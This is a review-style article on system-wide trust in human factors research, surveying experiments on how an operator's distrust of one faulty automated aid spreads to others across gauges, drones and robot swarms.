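# System-wide trust and the spread of distrust across multiple automated aids

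## One operator, several imperfect aids

System-wide trust is a term from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It means judging several automated aids as one system, so that when one errs, trust in the others falls too. Judging each aid only by its own record is called component-specific trust. Psychologists have run experiments on how people judge multiple aids since the early 1990s, using simulated factories, cockpit instruments, drones and smart homes, mostly with scripted aids whose error rates were fixed in advance. Some hold that people judge aids together by default, while others hold that people can and do judge them separately. There is also an argument that distrusting the other aids when one is faulty is sometimes right, since machines of the same make may share the same fault.

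Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, described a task in which each of 161 students supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew to their targets unaided, and automated target recognition (software that labels what a vehicle's sensor sees) marked each target as "enemy" or "friendly". The student could accept the label without checking it, or open the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds and judge for themselves. In some groups, one drone's labels were right 70% of the time and the other three drones' labels were always right, so students had to decide which drones' photographs to open.

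Suppose each drone finds ten targets and checking the photograph always shows whether the label is correct. Three of the forty labels are wrong, all from the first drone. A student who opens only that drone's ten photographs catches all three errors, while one who opens ten photographs at random from the whole fleet catches fewer than one on average. The student has to know which drone to doubt, however, and some of Shaw's students received neither accuracy figures nor feedback.

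### Trust, reliability and the two kinds of error

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the aid shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. So an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because they cannot do the job alone.

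Reliability is the share of cases in which the aid gives the right answer, which is 70% for the first drone. Calibration is the match between trust and reliability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the aid can do, and distrust when trust falls short. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates good aids from bad ones. Someone who trusts a 70% reliable drone and a perfect one almost equally has poor resolution, even if their trust in the fleet as a whole is about right.

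A single reliability figure does not distinguish false alarms, in which the aid signals something that is not there, from misses, in which it fails to signal something that is. With the drones, if "enemy" counts as the signal, a friendly truck labelled "enemy" is a false alarm and an enemy truck labelled "friendly" is a miss. The operator's behaviour divides similarly into compliance, which means acting on the aid's alarm, and reliance, which means taking its silence to mean that all is well. Dependence covers both and means acting on the aid's output without checking it. Usage varies between papers, and Lee and See use "reliance" for what this report calls dependence.

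*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms damage only compliance and misses damage only reliance. In the experiment, 32 students steered a drifting ball with a joystick while watching a difficult gauge. Some had an aid that announced gauge failures. In two groups the aid was right on 60% of the 80 trials, but its errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other. Students with the miss-prone aid still agreed with every correct alarm, but they agreed with its correct silences only 82% of the time, against 93% for students with a perfect aid, which is consistent with misses damaging only reliance.

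One aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure, so students could fully trust its silence, and they knew in advance which kind of error to expect. Yet in the seconds before any alarm, they steered clearly worse than students with a perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues took their worse steering as a sign that they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to. The groups had only about eight people each, but distrust seems to have spread within a single aid, from its alarms to its silences.

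### The two strategies

An operator using several aids can base trust on each aid separately or on the system as a whole. Under component-specific trust, one drone's errors do not affect the operator's trust in another. Under system-wide trust, in Shaw's wording, the treatment of each agent depends on the performance of the others. Lee and See had already named this dimension functional specificity, which is high when trust follows the capabilities of particular sub-functions and low when it follows those of the entire system.

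The claim that trust is system-wide has a strong form and a weak form. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) concluded from an experiment with two gauges that operators combine their experience of every aid into one perceived reliability for the whole system. Taken literally, this means that operators do not distinguish between the aids at all. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) count trust as system-wide if one component affects trust in another at all, and as component-specific only if operators distinguish between the components completely. This weak form is far easier to confirm. An operator who doubts the faulty drone a great deal and the sound ones very slightly shows system-wide trust by this standard, though most people would say that the operator had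 distinguished between the drones rather well. In what follows, system-wide trust means judging every aid partly or wholly by the performance of the whole set, to an extent that has to be measured.

All of this concerns one person and several machines. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) covers the separate question of how trust in a machine passes from one person to another.

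### How researchers measure the spread

A useful test of whether distrust spreads compares operators' trust in a sound aid when the other aid is faulty with their trust in it when the other aid works. Comparing trust in the sound aid with trust in the faulty one is not enough, because an operator might trust the sound drone far more than the faulty one and still trust it less than they would if both worked.

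Ross's *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (2008) is the clearest example of the design. Participants watched video clips from ground robots searching an office building and reported whether each clip showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Two aids gave recommendations. Both were right 95% of the time for some participants and 75% of the time for others, while a mixed group had one of each. Any spread of distrust would appear as lower trust in the 95% aid when it was paired with a 75% aid than when it was paired with another 95% aid.

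Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 Americans online to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, then to rate their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video on a scale from −3 to +3. A control group imagined the flight without the failure. Those who imagined the failure reported less trust, even in devices unrelated to the masks. But participants had no record of how the autopilot or the flaps had performed, so their low ratings were guesses about unknown devices and don't show that people disregard a good record.

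What to measure is a separate choice, and the common measures do not all pick up the same thing:

- Ratings capture the attitude itself. Ross used a single nine-point question at the end of the session, and Lopez and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100.
- Agreement is the share of trials on which the operator's answer matches the aid's. It is rather blunt, because a competent person who ignored a 95% reliable aid altogether would still agree with it most of the time.
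- Checking comes closest to dependence. In the drone task, opening the photograph is precisely what an operator who trusted the label would not bother to do.
- Response time picks up hesitation before acting on an alarm. It also rises when the task is hard.
- Accuracy gives the price of misplaced trust. A needless check of a perfect label costs time, but it costs accuracy only if the operator then overrules the label.

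Trust is only one of the things that drive behaviour, so rated trust and agreement may not change together. In Ross's data, the correlation between them was real but modest, at 0.37. Anyone reporting that "trust spread" therefore needs to state which measure changed.

### Averaging, pull-down and contrast

A small formula makes the difference between the two strategies exact. It is an invention for the purpose of illustration and comes from none of the studies cited:

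trust in aid *i* = (1 − *w*) × reliability of aid *i* + *w* × average reliability of all the aids

The weight *w* ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the operator judges by the group. Four drones at 70, 100, 100 and 100 have an average of 92.5.

| Weight *w* | Trust in the faulty drone | Trust in each sound drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fully component-specific) | 70 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 81.25 | 96.25 |
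| 1 (fully system-wide) | 92.5 | 92.5 |

As *w* rises, the sound drones lose trust and the faulty drone gains it. At *w* = 0.5, the operator overtrusts the faulty drone by 11.25 points and undertrusts each of the three sound drones by 3.75. The excess equals the combined shortfall because averaging redistributes trust without changing the total. In this fleet, the greater danger is that the operator will accept a bad label from the faulty drone without checking it.

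A single faulty aid lowers trust in perfect aids less when there are more of them. With *w* = 0.5, one aid that is 70% reliable lowers trust in a single perfect aid to 92.5, but with seven perfect aids, trust in each falls only to about 98. The formula assumes that the operator knows every aid's reliability and would otherwise be perfectly calibrated, whereas real operators have to learn the reliabilities from experience.

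The literature tends to conflate three patterns of results under one label, and only the first is averaging. In averaging, trust in the sound aid falls and trust in the faulty aid rises. In a one-way pull-down, the sound aid loses trust and the faulty one gains none, so total trust in the system falls. In a contrast effect, operators trust the sound aid more because it is paired with a faulty one. No value of *w* between 0 and 1 produces the last two patterns.

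Ross found hints of all three in one experiment by varying what people believed the aids were. The table shows the change, in standard deviations, in rated trust in an aid when its neighbour's reliability was different from its own rather than the same.

| What participants believed the aids were | 75% aid | 95% aid | Closest pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two robots of different types | +0.23 | −0.53 | Averaging |
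| Two robots of the same type | −0.01 | −0.37 | One-way pull-down |
| Two people | +0.59 | +0.35 | Contrast, for the better aid |

These differences are no more than hints, because each group had about 33 people and only two of the six differences were statistically significant: the fall in trust in the better aid among robots of different types, and the rise in trust in the poorer "person". The last row also does not show a pure contrast, which would have lowered trust in the poorer partner.

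Across the three kinds of pair, rated trust in the poorer aid rose from 5.59 to 6.03 on the nine-point scale when it was paired with a better one. Trust in the better aid fell from 7.07 to 6.84, but that drop was within the range of chance. Participants agreed with the better aid slightly less often in mixed pairs, 83% of the time against 85%, and their agreement with the poorer aid did not change. Averaging would raise the poorer aid and lower the better one, but the ratings showed only the rise and agreement showed only the fall. Ross suggested that timing might explain the difference, because participants gave their ratings from memory at the end, whereas agreement accumulated trial by trial.

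The clearest case of a contrast effect labeled as system-wide trust comes from Lopez and colleagues. Their 82 students used a simulated smart home that adjusted the lights in four rooms, perfectly at first. Then the living-room component dropped to 60% reliability. Among students who heard a single voice assistant for the whole house, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21 on the 100-point scale, while trust in the bedroom rose from 45 to 68. Trust in the kitchen and dining room rose similarly. Lopez and colleagues interpreted this as a system-wide strategy because one component's failure had coincided with changed trust in all the others. That fits their definition, but it is the opposite of a pull-down. A designer who saw only the label would expect operators to neglect the good components, but these students used them more.

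Lopez and colleagues raised a simpler explanation. Trust in every room began below 50 although every room worked perfectly, so the students may simply have still been adjusting their trust to match the rooms' performance. The design cannot rule this out because no comparison group continued with four perfect rooms.

An experiment needs another comparison group, in which all the aids are poor, to show whether operators average their trust across aids or only trust good aids less when a poor one is present. Ross included such a group, but Shaw's drone experiment compared a fleet with one faulty drone to a fleet with none. It could therefore show whether the sound drones lost trust, but not whether the faulty drone gained trust from being grouped with them.

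## The case for system-wide trust from instrument-monitoring experiments

The claim that people judge aids together by default rests mainly on experiments by the psychologist Stephen Rice and his collaborators, including Keller and Geels-Blair. Participants watched a panel of gauges, each with its own automated aid. Rice and his collaborators argue that a busy operator cannot fully understand how every aid works, and so relies on trust to decide which advice to accept. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* (Winter, Rice and Reid, 2014) applied the theory even to aids that have no logical connection with each other.

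Blair, Sandry and Rice (2012), in *An Expansion of System Wide Trust Theory Using in-Vehicle Automation*, recast system-wide trust theory as "system-wide assessment theory". Giving participants a little information about the reliability of one in-car device changed their reliability estimates and trust ratings for both that device and others. The theory therefore covers what people believe about the aids as well as how far they trust them. But these participants knew little about the other devices. In the gauge experiments, people could watch every aid at work, so any distrust of the reliable ones is harder to explain as guesswork.

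### Two gauges, then four

In Keller and Rice's experiment, 36 participants tracked a moving target, a task that stood in for flying a drone, while monitoring two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an aid whose advice they could accept or ignore. Rice and colleagues later gave the aids' reliability levels as 100%, 85% and 75%. The gauge studies that followed start from Keller and Rice's conclusion that operators form one perceived reliability for the whole system, and usually cite the journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009).

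Winter and colleagues list two weaknesses of Keller and Rice's experiment. With only two gauges, the unreliable aid was half the system, and the small group of participants all came from one university. The steering task raises another problem, because a person busy following a target may notice that an aid has erred without registering which one, and so doubt both. The results would look the same as if participants habitually judged aids together, but the cause would be poor attention or memory.

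In 2010, Rice and Geels changed several of these conditions. Winter and colleagues describe the experiment as having four gauges, no steering task, and three perfect aids for each imperfect one. The imperfect aid made misses, whereas Keller and Rice used false alarms. Participants who received accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability still showed the effect.

*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) describes a very similar experiment, possibly the same one, with four gauges and aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but Geels and colleagues still described participants' strategy as "largely" system-wide, based on how often participants agreed with the aids.

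Giving participants this information makes poor attention a less likely explanation. Someone who has been told that one aid is right 70% of the time and the other three are always right does not have to work out from experience which one to doubt. Participants may not have believed that any aid was perfect, but their performance improved, so they seem to have used at least some of what the experimenters told them. "Largely" also means that people may have told the aids apart to some degree.

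If operators treat aids as a group because they are busy, as the theory proposes, the effect should fade when they have no steering task and only watch the gauges, but it persisted. Perhaps four gauges are enough to keep a person busy, or perhaps workload was never the main cause. The two experiments cannot show which, because the number of gauges and the kind of error changed along with the workload. Rice and colleagues later suggested that much of the effect might be emotional rather than cognitive.

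### One faulty aid among eight

The largest panel in the series had eight gauges. Two 2013 publications describe it: Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark's *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*, and a conference paper, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice's *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory*. Seven aids were always right. The eighth was 70% reliable, and its errors were either all false alarms or all misses. According to Winter and colleagues, the eighth aid was also perfect in one condition, which provides the baseline needed to test whether distrust spreads. Both kinds of error reduced participants' dependence on the seven perfect aids.

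Moving from two gauges to eight changes how much of the system is faulty. In the averaging formula from the previous section, an operator with *w* = 1 treats every aid as having the average reliability of the set. The table applies this to panels of different sizes, each with one aid that is 70% reliable. The figures are calculated, not measured, and Keller and Rice used different reliability levels.

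| Number of aids | Share that is faulty | Average reliability | Trust each perfect aid would lose | Trust the faulty aid would gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 85 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 in 4 | 92.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 96.25 | 3.75 | 26.25 |

If each aid gives equally many recommendations, about one in seven would be wrong in a two-gauge panel, and an operator might understandably be wary of the whole panel. With eight gauges, only about one in 27 would be wrong, so an operator who lumped all the aids together should lose only a little trust in the perfect ones. This makes the eight-gauge panel a demanding test of whether distrust spreads, and finding a loss of trust in the perfect aids there shows that the effect does not depend on half the system being faulty.

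Rice and colleagues take this as evidence that people group aids together however many there are. But the size of the effect matters too. If one bad aid damaged trust in seven good ones as much as it damages trust in a single good one, that would rule out averaging and suggest something closer to the one-way pull-down. We can't tell which is right by comparing the published experiments, because they also differed in workload, reliability and type of error. Finding out would take a single experiment with panels of two, four and eight gauges and the same faulty aid in each.

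The evidence counts against the strong form of the theory. Lopez and colleagues, reviewing the gauge studies from outside the group, describe participants who lost trust in the unreliable aid and, to a lesser extent, in the reliable ones. If participants had perceived a single reliability for the whole system, they would have trusted all the aids equally. The gauge studies support the weaker claim that a faulty aid somewhat reduces trust in the good aids alongside it. Even that can matter in practice. Lopez and colleagues associate system-wide trust with slower responses, more checking and worse performance, and they cite a flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller (2011) in which performance suffered on both reliable and unreliable subsystems. They also point out that no theory yet predicts when people will judge aids together and when separately.

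These publications may report only three experiments, all with Rice as an author, so there may be less independent evidence than the number of publications suggests. Keller and Rice's conference paper and journal article both concern a two-gauge task, the four-gauge papers of 2010 and 2011 seem to describe the same work, and the two eight-gauge papers share a design and two authors.

### Why false alarms spread more distrust than misses

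Tunstall and colleagues found that false alarms spread more distrust than misses did. This held both for compliance with the perfect aids' alarms and for reliance on their silence.

They started from a model by the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer that treats compliance and reliance as separate responses to separate information. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) describes the model with two probabilities. The positive predictive value is the chance that something is wrong when there is an alarm, and false alarms lower it. The negative predictive value is the chance that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm, and misses lower it. A rational operator would base compliance only on the positive value and reliance only on the negative one.

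Suppose an aid checks 100 readings, 50 of which are real failures, and is right on 70 of them. If all 30 errors are false alarms, 50 of its 80 alarms are genuine, a positive predictive value of 62.5%, and all 20 of its silences are correct. If all 30 errors are misses, all 20 of its alarms are genuine, but only 50 of its 80 silences are correct. An operator who followed the model would doubt the first aid's alarms and the second aid's silences. Under the model, the operator would have no reason to doubt a perfect aid on the next gauge, or to let false alarms affect reliance on any aid.

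People depart from the model even with one aid. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues described earlier, false alarms seemed to make participants watch a gauge whose aid never missed a failure. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) reports an experiment in which a single aid helped people look for enemy targets in images. The results supported a theory with more than one process of trust over three rival models.

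One explanation, which Wiczorek and colleagues attribute to Rice and McCarley (2011), is that false alarms spread more distrust than misses partly because they are easier to notice. A false alarm draws the operator to the gauge, where they find nothing wrong. The operator may not notice a miss unless they happen to be looking at that gauge, which becomes less likely as the number of gauges grows.

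An obvious objection to this line of work is that the faulty aids often made only one kind of error, either false alarms or misses, whereas real aids make both. Perhaps false alarms reduce reliance only in the unusual case where the aid never misses a failure.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 students. Each student looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures of nine digits, shown for two seconds each. In two of the four blocks of trials, a cue two seconds before each picture indicated whether the 3 was present (red) or absent (green). Both colors were sometimes wrong in every condition. For some students, red cues were right 90% of the time and green cues either 75% or 95%. For the rest, green cues were right 90% of the time and the accuracy of red cues varied. Wiczorek and colleagues measured compliance as how much more willing a student was to report the digit after a red cue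 than with no cue, and reliance as how much less willing they were after a green one.

Reliance depended on how often the red cues were right, but compliance did not depend on the accuracy of the green cues. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, students made no measurable use of green cues, even though 90% of those were correct. When red cues were right 95% of the time, students did rely on the green cues. The difference was statistically clear (*p* = 0.004), and we calculate from the published test statistic that red-cue accuracy accounts for about a quarter of the variation in reliance between students. So the asymmetry can occur even when an aid's alarms and silences are both imperfect.

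Noticeability does not explain the result well either. A coloured cue appeared before every picture, and students learned after each trial whether they had been right, so misses were as noticeable as false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that students may still have paid closer attention to the red cues, or that people fear causing a miss more than a false alarm and so stop relying on the absence of an alarm after errors of any kind. Students lost ten points for either mistake, so the scoring did not justify that fear, but the button labels "threat" and "no threat" may have prompted it.

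The same students also trusted the cues too little in general. In the conditions with the better cues, someone who copied the cue every time would have scored 3.03 on *d′*, which measures how well a person distinguishes pictures with the digit from pictures without it. The students scored 2.05 and 2.39 in their two aided blocks. People may therefore overrule a good aid even without a faulty one beside it, which is why the condition with eight perfect aids is useful.

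A more recent experiment complicates these findings. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were made equally noticeable. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a talk on the same experiment, reports that the aid was either perfect or 70% reliable, and that the 70% versions included one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses. Rated trust fell by a similar amount for both kinds of error. Compliance was lower with the aid prone to false alarms, and reliance was lower with the aid prone to misses, broadly in line with Meyer's model.

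This does not contradict Wiczorek and colleagues, because false alarms can reduce reliance somewhat while misses reduce it more. But it counts against the idea that false alarms simply reduce trust more than misses do, as does an earlier experiment. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found no difference in trust between target recognition software with a low false-alarm rate and software with a high one when overall reliability was the same. Both experiments concerned a single aid, so neither shows what happens to trust in other aids. But they make it more plausible that distrust from false alarms spread further in the eight-gauge task partly because participants noticed false alarms more.

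Yamani also reported that trust statistically accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. If that also holds when people use several aids at once, a drop in reliance on a good aid is weaker evidence of distrust than a drop in compliance, because people may have started checking more without trusting the aid less.

Any extra spread of distrust from false alarms would matter to designers, who often have good reasons to accept false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a 2007 study of a cockpit traffic display, Wickens and Colcombe found that an alerting system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. They concluded that higher false-alarm rates could be justified because misses had serious consequences. But they studied only one alerting system. On a panel of eight, each false alarm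 may also make operators use the other seven aids less, so the best setting for a single aid might not be best for the whole panel.

### Students, scripted errors and short practice

The participants in the gauge experiments were mostly students at the universities running them, and they used aids whose errors the experimenters had planned, in sessions too short to resemble a job. Such experiments are enough to show that distrust can spread between unconnected aids, but they are much weaker evidence that it does so by default among trained operators.

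Training does change how people use an aid. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners and novices did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted a diagnostic aid, but the certified screeners complied with it more, by 1.6 standard deviations, and relied on it more, by 1.3. The comparison was small and left out three certified screeners who had chosen to work without the aid, so it probably overstates the gap. It also involved only one aid. Still, it suggests that how much students depend on an aid is a poor guide to how much professionals do.

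Scripting the errors lets the experimenter know exactly how reliable each aid is, but the error rates in these experiments were high. The faulty aids in the four-gauge and eight-gauge tasks erred around 30% of the time, a rate Yamani called unrealistically high. An aid can reach that rate through misses alone only if at least 30% of the readings are real failures, and few operators work with instruments that fail so often. If an aid erred once a month, each error might shock people more, or they might dismiss it as a fluke. The gauge experiments cannot show which reaction to expect.

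Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant change in their students' reliance between the first and second aided blocks of 100 trials each, so reliance seems to have settled quickly. This is some evidence that a little more practice would not have changed the gauge results, but 200 trials with one aid are weak evidence about months of work with several.

The newest support for the theory comes from outside Rice's group, in Jackson's (2026) master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*. Participants monitored two drones on their way to their goals while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. The study varied drone reliability (60% or 90%) and the type of error. A low-reliability drone reduced participants' trust in a perfectly reliable drone and their use of it. The result extends the gauge findings to vehicles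 and to a setting with several tasks, though again with very high error rates. Experienced operators may behave differently. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (2024) described a study in which an unreliable drone did not significantly reduce fighter pilots' trust in the reliable ones.

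## Evidence from uncrewed vehicles and swarms

The drone experiment in Shaw's report applies the four-gauge design to vehicles. Drones should be easier to tell apart than gauges because each has its own map position, route and targets, so an operator who finds a wrong label can see which drone it came from. Even so, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, concluded from what appears to be the same experiment that people apply system-wide trust to vehicles too. The drone-by-drone results in Shaw's later report to the Air Force, which funded the work, are more mixed than that conclusion suggests.

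### Four drones, with and without information

The students worked in a simulator that showed a large map of drones and targets, with a side panel for the label and the photograph. Two groups worked with the drone that was 70% accurate, and two worked with four drones that were always right. One group in each pair was "informed", meaning that the students were told each drone's accuracy before they began and, after every response, whether they had answered correctly. The uninformed groups were told neither. The researchers predicted that one inaccurate drone would lower trust in all four equally, and that information would partly undo this.

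Among the uninformed students with a faulty drone, trust ratings and checking were nearly the same for all four drones. Informed students rated the faulty drone lower than the others. Yet they were only slightly more accurate than the uninformed students, and their accuracy followed a similar pattern across the drones. Shaw concluded that even perfect knowledge of how each drone performs may not prevent system-wide trust. The results appear as bar charts without test statistics, so it is hard to say how certain most of these differences are.

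The uninformed students' uniform ratings could reflect either pure system-wide trust or ignorance of which drone was faulty. These students could discover a wrong label only by opening the photograph and disagreeing with it, and nobody told them afterwards who had been right. Suppose each drone finds ten targets, and a student opens half of the photographs and misjudges one in ten of those. The student would disagree with the faulty drone's labels about 1.7 times on average, and with each sound drone's labels 0.5 times. A student who missed this difference of about one disagreement over the whole session would trust all four drones equally, even without a tendency to judge them as a group. Equal ratings within one group also cannot show whether distrust had spread. Testing that requires a comparison with uninformed students whose four drones all worked.

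The informed students are a better test because they knew which drone to doubt. Walliser and colleagues report that informed students with an inaccurate drone were less accurate, were more likely to check the labels, spent longer on the photographs, and rated the other drones as less trustworthy, even though those drones were always right. These lower ratings seem to conflict with Shaw's report, in which informed students told the drones apart.

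Both can be true. With *w* = 0.5 in the averaging formula, the operator trusts the faulty drone far less than the sound ones but still trusts the sound ones too little. Shaw's report describes the gap between drones within one group, whereas Walliser and colleagues appear to describe the loss compared with a fleet that has no faulty drone. Together, they suggest that distrust spreads partially, and the gauge experiments also support no stronger conclusion.

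The other three effects are weaker evidence than they look. A student who accepted every label without opening any photographs would score 100% with a perfect fleet and 92.5% with a faulty drone in it, so accuracy can fall without any distrust. A sensible student would also check more with a drone that is wrong three times in ten. These measures can show whether distrust spreads only if researchers calculate them for the sound drones alone and compare the results with those for the same drones in a perfect fleet.

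Another odd result is that information changed the ratings so much and the accuracy so little. One possible reason is that the photographs were hard to read in 2.5 seconds. A student who judges photographs correctly 80% of the time would raise their accuracy on the faulty drone from 70% to 80% by checking every label and always following their own judgement, but this adds only 2.5 points across the fleet. Doing the same with one of the sound drones would lower fleet accuracy by 5 points. Knowing which drone to doubt therefore helps little if the student is not much more accurate than the software, and a few needless corrections to the other drones' labels would cancel the gain.

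Another possible reason is that students checked the drones that had no fault because they could. The drones flew themselves, so the students had little else to do, and opening a photograph required only time. In that case, checking would not be a sign of distrust.

A second experiment in Shaw's report gives some reason to take this seriously. Thirty participants each defended one zone with four simulated drones while an autonomous teammate defended a neighbouring zone with four more. Everyone started with $50 and stood to lose either $10 or $40 for a poor score. Participants with $40 at stake intervened more often in the teammate's zone, even though destroying the more valuable kind of enemy there earned 30 points, compared with 50 if they left it to the teammate. They let fewer enemies through but did not score significantly higher.

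Shaw treats intervention as a behavioural measure of trust, and so interprets the result as lower trust under higher risk. But people may also want a backup when more money is at stake, however much they trust the teammate. If checking also rises with the stakes in real missions, operators might open photographs even from drones they trust completely.

The drone experiment also does not show which kind of information helped, because the informed groups received both accuracy figures and feedback. With accuracy figures, a student knows where to look from the first target onwards. Feedback works more slowly, because the student has to remember which drone made each error, but it also gives them a reason to believe the figures. Feedback might even do harm, since it makes every wrong label conspicuous, and in the gauge experiments more noticeable errors seemed to spread more distrust.

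The same team published a journal article on the question in 2023, *Exploring system wide trust prevalence and mitigation strategies with multiple autonomous agents*. All three publications come from this team and may share some data, so they are best treated as a single line of evidence.

### Two drones and a collision-avoidance aid

In Jackson's 2026 thesis, a low-reliability drone reduced trust in a perfectly reliable one. The thesis is useful as a test from a different laboratory, and its main addition is multitasking. Participants managed a collision-avoidance aid while monitoring two drones, which is closer to a real operator's job than watching labels arrive. The patterns in performance, trust and dependence pointed to a system-wide strategy.

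The design compares a 60% drone with a 90% one, so the result suggests that distrust grows as the faulty vehicle gets worse, as averaging predicts. For illustration, the table applies the formula with *w* = 0.5 to Jackson's two fleets and to Shaw's. Its values are calculated rather than measured.

| Fleet | Average reliability | Trust in each perfect drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two drones, at 60% and 100% | 80 | 90 |
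| Two drones, at 90% and 100% | 95 | 97.5 |
| Four drones, one at 70% and three at 100% | 92.5 | 96.25 |

An operator with the same tendency to average would lose 10 points of trust in the perfect drone in Jackson's worst fleet, but under 4 points in Shaw's. Jackson's experiment therefore had a better chance of detecting a spread of distrust, because the faulty drone was half the system. Keller and Rice's two-gauge experiment was less convincing for the same reason. A drone that is right 60% of the time is also an extreme case. If the operator has only two answers to choose from, it is barely better than guessing, and few organisations would keep flying it.

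Multitasking makes the experiment more realistic, but, as in Keller and Rice's steering task, a busy participant may not notice which aid has erred. The thesis therefore shows that the effect occurs under a realistic workload, but not whether it comes from a habit of grouping the drones or from a lack of attention.

Jackson's set-up also had a collision-avoidance aid running at the same time, so it could show whether distrust spreads from a drone to a different kind of aid. The main finding, however, concerns the second drone.

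### Swarms that lose robots

An operator can try to keep a separate record for each of two or four drones, but not for each of hundreds. A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by simple local rules, each adjusting its movement to that of its nearest neighbours, with little or no central control. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and two Pittsburgh universities have used swarms to study system-wide trust on a much larger scale.

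Capiola and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2020. They showed people recordings of swarms searching for targets after some of the robots had become disabled, and asked how willing they would be to rely on each swarm in a future search. People were more willing to rely on swarms that had lost 5% or 15% of their robots than on those that had lost 20% or 50%. But the viewers could not steer the swarm and had no stake in its success.

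*Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021) addressed both weaknesses. Its 23 participants, members of the public from a midwestern American city, each supervised a simulated swarm of 256 robots in six three-minute searches. One minute into each search, between 5% and 50% of the robots became disabled. From then on the participant could change the swarm's heading once, whenever they chose, and earned ten cents for every target the swarm found. Afterwards they rated the swarm's trustworthiness and their willingness to rely on it, both from 1 to 5. Hamdan and colleagues also timed how long participants waited before changing the heading, assuming that people who trusted the swarm would wait longer.

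| Robots disabled | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Willingness to rely (1–5) | Wait before intervening (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33 |
| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19 |
| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25 |
| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26 |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 29 |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14 |

All three measures were lower at 50% than at 5%, as the researchers had predicted, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is not good evidence that losing robots has no effect on trust. The pandemic cut data collection short, and Hamdan and colleagues calculated that with 23 people they could reliably detect only effects that explained at least about 5% of the variation. The effects they observed explained 3% to 4%, so real effects of that size could easily have failed the test.

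The waiting times are the least informative measure. They varied greatly between participants and had almost no correlation with either rating. Participants could change the heading only once, so they might have waited for the best moment or acted early to gain more searching time, and neither choice has much to do with trust.

The ratings fell much less than the number of working robots did. Between the mildest and the most severe loss, the swarm went from about 243 working robots to 128, while rated trustworthiness dropped by 0.58 on a scale with a range of four points. Robots cannot be converted exactly into rating points, so this does not prove that people trusted the damaged swarm too much. But the drop does not look like the collapse of trust expected under the strongest versions of the theory.

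Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) revisited the question in an online experiment, reported in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*. Each participant again saw swarms with different shares of disabled robots, but this time the analysis controlled for how many targets each swarm found. People were still less willing to rely on swarms that had lost more robots, and they rated those swarms as less cohesive, worse at avoiding obstacles and finding targets, and less efficient at exploring the terrain. Capiola and colleagues interpreted the lower willingness to rely and the lower ratings for finding targets and exploring as support for system-wide trust.

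Controlling for the number of targets found removes one obvious explanation, that people trusted the damaged swarms less because they had just watched them find fewer targets. The remaining loss of trust may still have been reasonable. The question was about relying on the swarm, and a swarm that has lost half its robots has less spare capacity even if its latest score is good.

As an invented example, suppose the swarm finds a target if at least one working robot passes over it, and each robot has a 2% chance of doing so. With *n* working robots, the chance of finding the target is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

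| Working robots | Chance of finding each target |
| --- | --- |
| 243 | 99% |
| 128 | 92% |
| 64 | 73% |

When this swarm shrinks from 243 robots to 128, its score falls by about 7 percentage points. Halving the swarm again lowers the score by another 20. Two swarms with similar scores can therefore have very different prospects, and someone who saw that half the robots were gone would be right to trust the smaller swarm less in a longer or more dangerous search.

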